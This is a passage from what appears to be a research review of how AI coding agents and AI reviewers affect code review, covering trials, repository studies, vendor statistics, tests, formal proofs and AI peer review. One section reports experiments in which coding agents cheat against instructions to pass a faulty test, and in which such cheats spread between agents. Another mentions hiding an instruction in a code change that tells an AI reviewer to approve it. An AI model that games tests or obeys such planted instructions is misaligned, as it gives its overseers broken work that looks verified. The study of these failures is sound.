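Timed studies usually end when the worker hands over the result. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the reviewer recognises every bad draft, and acknowledge that their figures leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, which would be nearly 2% of all its drafts. The 1.12-fold speedup saves only 44 minutes a task. If one task in ten went out with an error that the professional wouldn't have made, the time saved would be cancelled out if each error took an average of 440 minutes to deal with, little more than the time needed to do one task again.

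The early METR trial recorded how long developers spent fixing their code after a colleague had reviewed it, which is closer to a measure of escaped defects. Lijo found that this time averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 minutes without, on the 230 tasks with a record. The difference could be due to chance, and the measure covers only the faults that the colleague noticed, not those that reached users.

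Even an audit can miss the most serious errors, such as the care-home brief's omission of night-shift agency staff. Lijo defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, so the auditor has to know what the owner wanted the work for.

Audits also need far more tasks than these trials included. Researchers would have to audit about 1,060 independent tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in escaped errors from 5% to 8%, at the usual 5% significance level. The early METR trial had 246 tasks in total, and the second had just over 800.

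## What code repositories, delivery records and surveys show

Software projects keep a dated record of every pull request, comment and approval, so researchers can study far more reviews than any timed trial could include. The records show what reviewers did, but rarely whether the code was good.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Their 11,429 reviews came from public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. The share of approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

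Approvals rose less between the first and second halves of people's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. The median time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have become habituated and stopped looking closely after a run of good changes. They may have learned, correctly, that the agents deserved more trust. Or they may have had too much to review. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, because they would expect a reviewer with justified trust to approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before.

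That expectation is doubtful. In Lijo's model, a calibrated reviewer checks less as drafts improve. Comments are also a poor measure of effort, since someone who reads every line of a better change will find less to criticise. Yu and colleagues point out that the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but this could be because people usually approve a change when they have few objections to it.

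A follow-up on the same data weakens the case for habituation a little. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for signs of declining care in the wording of 10,104 comments. Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but the later ones were about as long as the early ones and no less specific or constructive.

The approval rate is the share of reviews that were approvals, not the share of pull requests that reviewers approved. A pull request approved after two rounds of comments has a rate of one in three, while one approved after a single round has a rate of one in two. The rise from 27.9% to 42.4% means that reviews per approval fell from about 3.6 to 2.4. Either better code or less demanding reviewers would have that effect.

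Yu and colleagues have some evidence that better agents weren't the cause. Approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, and pull requests didn't get smaller. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half the reviewers contributed 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating the two effects. Some reviewers probably also instructed the agents, and if they got better at this with practice, the code would have improved with their experience.

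Workload can't easily explain the whole pattern either. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agent-written ones rose. Reviewers who were short of time might have been more lenient with both. The longer delays don't prove overload, because they are measured from when the pull request opens and include nights, weekends and, for a second review, the time spent on revisions.

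Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't choose between these explanations. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) measures quality in a different set of 37,623 pull requests, from five coding agents and comparable human contributors. In the 90 days after merging, no agent's code needed more maintenance per line than human code. Developers reversed changes by one agent, Codex, half as often as human changes, and changes by another, Devin, 1.3 times as often.

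It was therefore reasonable to trust agents to some extent, but not to trust them all equally. Among the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied who handled more than one agent, approval rose by about the same amount for Codex (9.4 points) as for Devin (8.7 points). Reviewers may therefore have become less strict with agents in general, though the comparison rests on only 75 pairings of a reviewer with an agent.

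### More changes reviewed, but by whom?

Agarwal and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend in the histories, up to February 2026, of 2,860 public projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests. In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 the figure was about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for human-written ones. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

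The two findings are compatible because Agarwal and colleagues measured how often anyone reviews an agent's work, while Yu and colleagues measured what happens when someone does. If a project starts reviewing routine changes that it used to merge unread, many of the new reviews will be quick approvals, so the approval rate will rise and comments per review will fall even if nobody has become less careful. The periods studied also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025 and agent-written pull requests were rare in Agarwal and colleagues' sample before May.

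Projects also seem to choose which changes to review. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of agents' reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type.

Who did the reviewing is harder to settle. This table shows how an average project in the sample handled the pull requests it merged.

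| Humans who examined the pull request | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The 34.5% is higher than the recent 12% because it covers the whole period and gives small projects as much weight as large ones.

If the person who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agent-written pull requests had independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If that person counts as the author, the share for agent-written pull requests falls to 25.4%.

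The right count depends on the kind of error. The person who invoked the agent is well placed to notice that it misunderstood the request, but badly placed to notice a mistake in the request itself, such as the charity analyst's failure to ask about night-shift agency staff. The lower count is the right one for mistakes in the request.

The choice of projects matters just as much. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the human ones had no recorded review. But AI systems did much of this reviewing. The paper's figures imply that people reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones.

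### A company that tripled its pull requests

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

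The company almost exactly met the goal. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

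Falling percentages of a growing total can be misleading, so the table converts them into approximate counts for every 100 pull requests there were at the start.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed far more than before, but most of the increase was in approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The flat number of commented reviews suggests that reviewers had little spare capacity for detailed work, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

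Despite this shortage, the company merged about the same proportion of its pull requests as before by letting more of them skip human review. The goal may have encouraged this, since it was based on the number of pull requests merged, regardless of how closely anyone had read them.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But their estimates imply that each developer made 1.4 times as many reversals as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests. Users may therefore have encountered more failures even though the rate didn't rise. These measures also miss faults that take months to appear.

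AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time probably wasn't due to repairs. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

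### Figures from companies that sell the remedy

Several firms that sell tools for managing software teams publish statistics from their customers' systems. The samples are very large, but the firms have a commercial interest in showing that teams need better measurement or faster review.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The median wait for a first review was 157% longer in the high-use quarters, and the median time in review was 442% longer. Merges that neither a person nor an AI had reviewed were up 31%.

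The 31% is the increase in unreviewed merges, not their share of all merges. If Faros measured the change in that share, the increase would be, for example, from 10 unreviewed pull requests in 100 to about 13. If it counted unreviewed merges instead, some of the increase reflects the 16% rise in merges per developer.

The review times come mostly from task-tracking software, where a task can be marked "in review" while nobody is reading it. The average time a task spent in progress before review rose by 225%, slightly more than the 200% rise in average review time. A shortage of reviewers doesn't readily explain that earlier slowdown. Developers were also handling 67% more pull requests a day, so they may have been trying to do too many things at once.

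Some of the figures are inconsistent. Faros reports that monthly incidents, such as outages, rose by 58%, and that incidents per pull request rose by 243%. But merges per developer rose by 16%, so if the number of developers stayed constant, incidents per pull request would have risen by only about 36%. The figures may come from different groups of companies, because Faros needed data from only six companies to report a measure. It also left out results that weren't statistically significant, and had no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed the same.

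LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) draws on 8.1 million pull requests and separates those that agents opened from those that people wrote with AI help.

| 75th percentile, in minutes | Wait before review starts | Time from then to merging |
|---|---|---|
| Opened by an agent | 1,055 | 382 |
| Written by a person with AI | 496 | 194 |
| Written without AI | 201 | 252 |

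Teams merged 32.7% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of those that people wrote without AI.

In the LinearB article *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't*, Pearson attributes the long wait to overwhelmed reviewers and ends by offering the company's AI review product. LinearB's own report suggests another cause. Teams often give agents minor, low-priority tasks, and no colleague is pressing for the result. In that case, the pull requests wait because reviewers sensibly put other work first. The low merge rate is also ambiguous, since reviewers may have rejected the pull requests after careful review or never looked at them.

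By contrast, Plandek, another vendor, reports in its *2026 Engineering Productivity Benchmarks* (2026) that review became faster over six months in teams that used agents. The time to complete a piece of work fell by 16%, but the time to deliver value fell by only 4%. Much of the remaining delay was therefore outside review.

Secondary accounts often credit these numbers to the wrong organisation. Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* attributes three findings to the 2025 report from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery: 21% more tasks completed, 98% more pull requests merged and a 441% rise in review time. The first two come from Faros' July 2025 analysis, as its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* shows, and the third comes from Faros' 2026 report.

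DORA based its 2025 report on interviews and a survey of nearly 5,000 people (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvements DORA found were real but not huge.

*Agentic Code Review* makes a different mistake. It says the defect rate per developer rose "from 9% to 54%", but each figure is the growth in bugs per developer in a separate Faros sample, not a defect rate.

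### The load on experienced maintainers

In open-source projects, a few experienced maintainers review contributions from anyone. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) estimated how AI changed that work. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, officially supported only some programming languages when its preview began in June 2021. The study compared contributors to Microsoft's open-source projects who used supported languages with those who used other languages, before and after the launch.

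Less active contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The core developers reviewed 6.5% more and committed 19% fewer changes of their own. The comparison between languages is better evidence of cause than a before-and-after difference, because other changes in those years would have affected both groups of languages.

But the extra reviews alone don't seem to account for the lost coding. Suppose a core developer spends 10 hours a week reviewing and 20 writing code. Reviewing 6.5% more would take 39 minutes, but writing 19% less would free almost four hours. Each review would also have to take about 30% longer to fill that time. The study looked at an early tool that suggested code as people typed, so its result is a weak guide to what happens when agents submit whole changes.

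Faster review may attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied projects that adopted the AI reviewer GitHub introduced in February 2025. Human contributors' pull requests got through review faster, but at first projects received so many more of them that maintainers' workload rose. People later submitted fewer, while the number of pull requests from automated accounts stayed above its earlier level and those requests took longer to merge. Most of these accounts were simple rule-based programs, not AI agents. Bartolucci and Vivo's model leaves out such responses.

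Some projects have tried to reduce the number of submissions they receive. Xu and colleagues report that in January 2026 cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because AI-generated reports had taken up much of the maintainers' time and led to few useful findings. This is better evidence of a shortage of maintainers' time than long review times are, because the project gave up help it had been willing to pay for. But it is a single case, and it concerns security reports rather than code.

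According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most projects with a policy on AI allow AI assistance, generally on the condition that contributors disclose it and a person takes responsibility. Studies link such policies with more disclosure and longer review discussions, so the policies may improve scrutiny without saving maintainers time.

### What developers say about trust

Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, report that 30% of developers in DORA's 2025 survey had little or no trust in AI-generated code. They also describe an analysis of 1,110 written answers from Google engineers about how AI tools had affected their work over the previous three months. Engineers mentioned the burden of checking AI output in connection with all ten main uses, from writing code to learning. One wrote that reviewing someone else's code "is so much harder than writing it".

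LinearB asked engineering leaders, "How confident are you in the quality of AI-generated code or suggestions?" About 46% were somewhat or extremely confident, 33% were neutral and 21% lacked confidence. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 94 people, which would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The result isn't comparable with DORA's 30% because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

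Distrust doesn't seem to keep developers from using AI. He et al. cite a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily. Answers about trust also don't show how much people check. A sceptical reviewer with 20 pull requests waiting may approve them without reading them. Nor does trust always mean poor judgement, since a reviewer who trusts AI may be right about its error rate.

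Questions about specific behaviour would be more useful. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology start-up, asked engineers whether they read every changed line in agents' pull requests and whether they knew when an agent had prepared a pull request that came from a colleague's account. Only two engineers took part, but a large survey could ask the same questions.

### Telling a limit from a delay

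Review can become much slower without limiting what a team produces. Suppose a team has 20 pull requests open and merges 10 a day, so each takes two days on average. After adopting AI, it has 60 open and merges 12 a day. Each now takes five days on average, but the team is merging more. If the number open stays at 60, reviewers are keeping up with new pull requests.

A queue that keeps growing is a better sign that review has reached its limit, provided the queue includes only work that is ready for review. *Who Approved This?* notes that a pull request may be opened before the work is finished, so the time from opening to approval can include some of the writing. Review may also have reached its limit when the queue is stable, if authors hold work back because they know it will wait.

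The team also needs to record how many hours each reviewer spends reviewing, because a team average would not show differences between reviewers. For example, the only person who understands the payment system may be fully occupied while colleagues have time to spare.

The number of merged pull requests is a poor measure by itself. At the company He and colleagues studied, someone looking only at that number could have concluded that review was no obstacle, because the company relaxed its review instead of merging less. Output has to be counted at a constant standard, which means also tracking how many changes somebody examined closely and how many errors escaped. Later stages also matter, because if approved code then waits a week for release, faster review will only lengthen that queue.

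The most direct way to test whether review limits output is to change the amount of reviewing time available. A company could give some teams, chosen at random, an extra qualified reviewer for two months. If those teams delivered more work than the other teams without releasing more errors, review had been limiting them. If their pull requests merged sooner but they delivered no more work, review had been slow but had not limited their output. A cheaper but less reliable test would compare ordinary weeks with weeks when the main reviewer is on holiday, provided nobody approves work without checking it properly.

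## How far tests and AI reviewers can replace human review

A team short of reviewing time can add reviewers or hand some of the checking to software, traditionally tests and more recently AI reviewers. How much the software can take over depends largely on where the standard of correctness comes from.

### What a passed test establishes

A payroll program passes a test when it produces the result that somebody specified for one set of inputs. If that result is £500 for 40 hours at £12.50 an hour, it comes from a person's arithmetic and the pay rule they had in mind. In other tests, it comes from a published table or from the old version's output, including any mistakes. A test can therefore fail because the specified result is wrong.

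Maintainers would also have good reason to reject a change that passes every test but duplicates existing code or is too tangled for anyone to alter safely later. Monperrus cites coding agents' success on more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks as evidence that they can take over from human reviewers, but success on SWE-bench means passing tests, so maintainers might still reject the code.

### Checking the tests

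Suppose the charity pays a higher rate for hours worked after 11 p.m., and a coding agent misreads this as a higher rate for the whole of any shift that runs past 11 p.m. If the agent also writes the tests, they will probably check for the same wrong rate, and so pass even though the payroll is wrong. Such tests still have some use, because they catch slips in the code and show the team when a later change alters its behaviour.

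A person could instead write acceptance tests from the pay policy and hide them from the agent so that it can't tailor its code to them. This works less well if the agent can keep resubmitting. If a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing the hidden tests by luck, and the agent submits 20 different wrong programs, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reserving a few tests for the final version would help.

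Mutation testing measures how good the tests are by deliberately breaking the code. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests fail on 150 of 200 copies, the mutation score is 75%. The other 50 copies point to behaviour the tests may not cover, though some will be false alarms because the change makes no difference to the result. For example, paying overtime from "40 hours or more" instead of "over 40 hours" changes nobody's pay, since someone who works exactly 40 hours has no extra hours.

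Mutation testing wouldn't expose the night-rate mistake. The agent's tests could catch every altered copy of the wrong rule and score 100%. If the agent had left the night rate out, the tool would have no night-rate code to alter.

### What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof can cover every possible input, rather than the single example a test covers. The programmer states in a precise language what the program should do, and proof-checking software such as Lean confirms that each step of the proof follows. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, because a faulty step will fail the check even if it is persuasive.

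The proof may still establish the wrong thing. Suppose someone proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy that statement too, so the statement should also have required the output to contain exactly the items that went in. Similarly, a proof that nobody earns less than the minimum wage for their recorded hours doesn't show that everyone is paid at least the minimum wage for the hours they work if the charity doesn't record handover time.

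Proving a program correct can still save a lot of review, since a person may have to read a page of definitions instead of thousands of lines of code. But that person needs to know what the program is for, and many requests are too vague to turn into precise definitions.

### Agents that cheat to pass a faulty test

A faulty test can also encourage cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave coding agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents could submit correct code anyway, report the test, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code to produce whatever the test expected.

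Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% cheated in the first round of a team experiment, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the team agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once a teammate's cheat was listed as accepted in the team's shared record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. But models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

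Adding an AI reviewer solved only part of the problem. It approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, almost always one labelled as rejected. That is 34%, close to the 33% who cheated in the team experiment before seeing anything, so some of them might have cheated anyway. Another experiment gives clearer evidence that a label isn't enough to stop copying. When a line was added saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% but was still 68%.

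Honest agents' warnings that named the faulty test worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A team should also repair the test, and could keep rejected code out of the record that other agents read. Every problem in these experiments had a faulty test, so the results don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

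Agents may also learn to please an AI reviewer. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

### The case for ending routine human review

Monperrus argues that AI reviewers should replace people for most code changes, including bug fixes and small new features, as some teams have already decided. The argument rests on three claims.

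One of Monperrus's arguments is that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost. An agent can read the changed files together with their history and tests, fix the problems it finds and rerun the tests, at any hour. It can also write explanations that spread knowledge of the code. The studies Monperrus cites on the quality of AI review date from 2022 and 2023, so they provide little evidence about current models. Monperrus relies on Czerwonka and colleagues to show that human reviewers are weak, but they did not measure the share of defects that reviewers missed. And explanations spread knowledge only if people read them. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose some informal learning and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring.

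Monperrus also claims that having people review everything agents write is a dead end, because reviewers will approve code that looks right, and the queue will grow as agents get faster. The rise in silent approvals at the company studied by He and colleagues is consistent with this. But even if hurried human review is worthless, AI review isn't necessarily good enough. A team could also ask its agents for fewer changes.

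The remaining claim is that human review now takes more time than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours on it, and as AI reviewers catch more errors, fewer are left for people to find. The conclusion depends on how much harm the remaining errors would do, which Monperrus doesn't estimate.

Suppose 10% of changes contain an error and an AI reviewer misses 30% of them, which leaves errors in 3% of changes. A person then spends 20 minutes reviewing each change and catches 70% of the remaining errors. If each escaped error loses 600 minutes of work, human review saves an average of 12.6 minutes per change, which is less than the review takes. If each loses 6,000 minutes, it saves 126 minutes, far more than the review takes. So Monperrus could easily be right about mistakes that lose little time, and the paper keeps human approval for high-risk changes.

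It also keeps people involved where correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. This exception may cover more cases than it seems to. In the care-home example, nobody had told the AI system that the director was thinking about council contracts.

### Objections and replies

An AI reviewer may approve a change it has misunderstood, where a person would admit to being unsure. Monperrus suggests using several agents, requiring all of them to approve, and training them to report their uncertainty. But requiring unanimous approval also holds up more sound changes. If three reviewers each independently object to 10% of sound changes, together they will hold up about 27%, and somebody will have to resolve those objections.

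Someone could also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a proposed change, such as a comment telling it to approve the change. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this and that human reviewers don't share this weakness. The danger is greatest in public projects, where strangers can submit code.

Another objection is that only a person can judge whether a change fits a system's long-term design. Monperrus replies that this judgement belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews, since ordinary reviewers rarely comment on it. That is sensible, but people still have to make the judgement there, and somebody still has to notice when a small change departs from the design.

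Monperrus answers the ethical objection in much the same way. A change might collect data that users reasonably expect to stay private, and Monperrus would address this in the requirements and by monitoring the software after release. People would also examine changes that agents flag as risky. But an agent won't flag a privacy problem it doesn't recognise, and this weakness affects any system in which the AI reviewer decides which changes people see. Sending people a random sample of approved changes would at least show how often agents miss such problems.

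### When two checks miss the same errors

An AI reviewer may miss the same kinds of mistakes as the model that wrote the code. This is the hardest objection to answer, and Catalini and colleagues also raised it as a warning.

Suppose there are 100 errors and each of two checks misses 30 of them. If the misses are independent, the second check misses 30% of the 30 errors the first one missed, so 9 get through both. If the misses are correlated, the second check might miss 70% of those errors, so 21 get through. It still misses 30 overall, because it misses only 9 of the 70 errors the first check caught. Scoring each check separately therefore can't show how much their misses overlap. To measure that, a team has to run both checks on the same errors and count how many both miss.

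For security, Monperrus replies that teams can use specialised models, which have beaten traditional tools at finding vulnerabilities. That shows they are good reviewers, but they could still miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools to measure how much the errors they missed overlapped. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, while all of them together found 93. Running the same model three times found no new errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

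They still missed some of the same errors. Litvak's results list eleven systems, counting different settings of one model separately. All eleven missed 7 errors in 100, compared with about one in 6,500 if their misses had been independent. All seven were omissions that Litvak had made by deleting something from a paper. One paper had lost its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged this. The omission of agency staff from the care-home brief is the same kind of error. Litvak had no human reviewers for comparison, so people might have missed these omissions too.

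The best system, GPT-5.5, cost about 30 cents a paper but made 512 comments on the ten papers. At two minutes per comment, an author would need about an hour and forty minutes to consider the comments on a single paper. Litvak didn't check how many of the comments were wrong.

### Giving the reviewer something to check against

False alarms may be less common than that suggests. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also ran twelve reviewing systems on unaltered copies. Most had false-positive rates below 10%, although this excluded criticisms open to interpretation. The choice of model mattered most for finding errors. Given the same instructions, three leading models had detection rates that differed by about 50 percentage points.

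Some systems found more errors because they could run code or retrieve cited papers. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could run code. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, which always retrieves cited papers, found 47% of the astrophysics citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage on machine learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature.

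This fits Sadler's point that a second reader of an essay isn't an independent check. An AI reviewer with access to the wage tables and staffing records can discover that a plausible figure is wrong, while one that only rereads the brief relies on much the same knowledge as the system that wrote it. Access isn't enough, though, since Lijo's AI reviewer often didn't open its sources when its instructions understated the error rate.

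### How scientists rated AI reviews

Planted errors have known answers, but much of a good review depends on judgement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

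| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more likely to be important. GPT-5.2's lead on the combined measure is unlikely to be due to chance. The format may have helped it, though, because Kim and colleagues limited AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers could write as many as they liked and include minor points. In total, the best humans received more than twice as many ratings that met all three standards (544 against GPT-5.2's 259). An author who wants every serious problem found may care more about that total than about the percentage.

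About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of these were correct. But two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two humans. Three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the human criticisms, though they commented on the same part of the paper for 83% of them. Adding an AI reviewer to a panel of people would therefore contribute more than adding a third AI reviewer to two others.

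These figures describe the criticisms reviewers made, not the errors they missed. Every paper in the sample also ended up in a leading journal, so the results can't show whether AI reviewers would stop a fatally flawed paper.

### What happened when projects adopted AI reviewers

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.02 million pull requests from 207 public software projects as the projects moved from human review to AI models and then to AI agents. The time to a decision fell by 2.5 days per thousand lines of code in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and by 4.5 days in those that moved quickly to agents. It didn't change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers.

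Zhong and colleagues found that faster decisions didn't come with better review quality, but they measured quality indirectly, by counting warning signs in the process such as very large changes or missing descriptions. Between 69% and 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one warning sign, compared with 78% to 94% of pull requests in most groups that involved AI. The main reason for the difference was a sign that appears when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests, which happens automatically when an AI reviewer runs on every change. Relying on one reviewer this much could be a problem if that reviewer has blind spots, but the study didn't count defects.

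Its account of what people did after the AI review is more worrying. In most reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, the agents summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. If the person relied on the agent's summary, the change was checked only once, even though the team might record both an AI review and a human review.

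### Choosing between ideas

The AI reviewers discussed so far examined finished work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied whether AI models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. No test can show which proposal is better, so they compared the models' choices with the preferences of ten researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree on 77%.

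With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than guessing and the other models did no better. The others included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure also needs care, because the researchers' initial preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by having researchers discuss their disagreements, then keeping only pairs on which one researcher felt confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart out of five. People may therefore have little advantage over AI on closer choices. The researchers also had only about 6 minutes to assess each proposal alone and 4 to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough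 resources to form a considered opinion.

Some of the models' mistakes look avoidable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

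AI does much better once somebody has defined the problem and the measure of success. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents tried to reduce failures such as deception in other models, and public benchmarks could measure the results. The agents' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers.

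In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### Which checks to hand over

Software can take over checks against known answers, provided someone rereads each test when the rule behind it changes.

There is a reasonable case for relying on tests and an AI reviewer instead of human review for routine code changes that are easy to reverse. The tests should come from the requirements, not from the agent that wrote the code, and the reviewer should be a different model that can run the program. No study described here randomly assigned changes to AI or human review and counted the defects each missed, so a team that tries this should keep auditing a sample of the changes.

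Human review is harder to replace for reports and analyses. An AI reviewer with access to the sources can find many of the errors on the page, often including some that people miss, but it is weak at noticing omissions. The human reviewer should therefore ask what the document ought to contain before reading it.

The evidence for letting AI choose the problem or the standard is much weaker. The charity could ask an AI system to suggest costs the analyst has overlooked, and it might well suggest agency staff on night shifts. Someone who knows why the director asked for the brief still has to decide whether that cost belongs in it.

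## How teams have reorganised review

Few teams have waited for trials of AI review before changing how they work. Many have written about the results, and Agarwal and colleagues used these accounts to build a theory of how coding agents affect code review.

### What practitioners think is happening

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026 about code review. An AI system labelled the passages, and the researchers worked out by hand how the ideas fitted together. Their theory has 26 factors, such as reviewers' workload and skill, and 67 links between them.

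Agents produce more code, so reviewers have more to read and read it less closely. Reviewers who skim a change don't learn how the new code works, so they are less able to judge the next change to it. They also get less practice at finding faults. Teams can spend more hours on review, but practitioners find long stretches of it draining, and many think that people who stop writing code gradually lose the ability to judge it.

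This loop could level off before attention runs out. Suppose a heavier load cuts the attention each change gets by 10 points, and each cut weakens understanding enough to cause another cut half as large. The total loss (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on) would level off at 20 points. If each cut caused another of the same size, attention would eventually run out. The theory specifies the direction of each effect but not its size, so it can't predict which would happen.

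Practitioners also think reviewers check AI code less and approve it faster because it usually looks clean and follows conventions. Sceptical reviewers read more closely and take longer. Even a conscientious reviewer who concentrates on a change's overall design may never learn how the details work.

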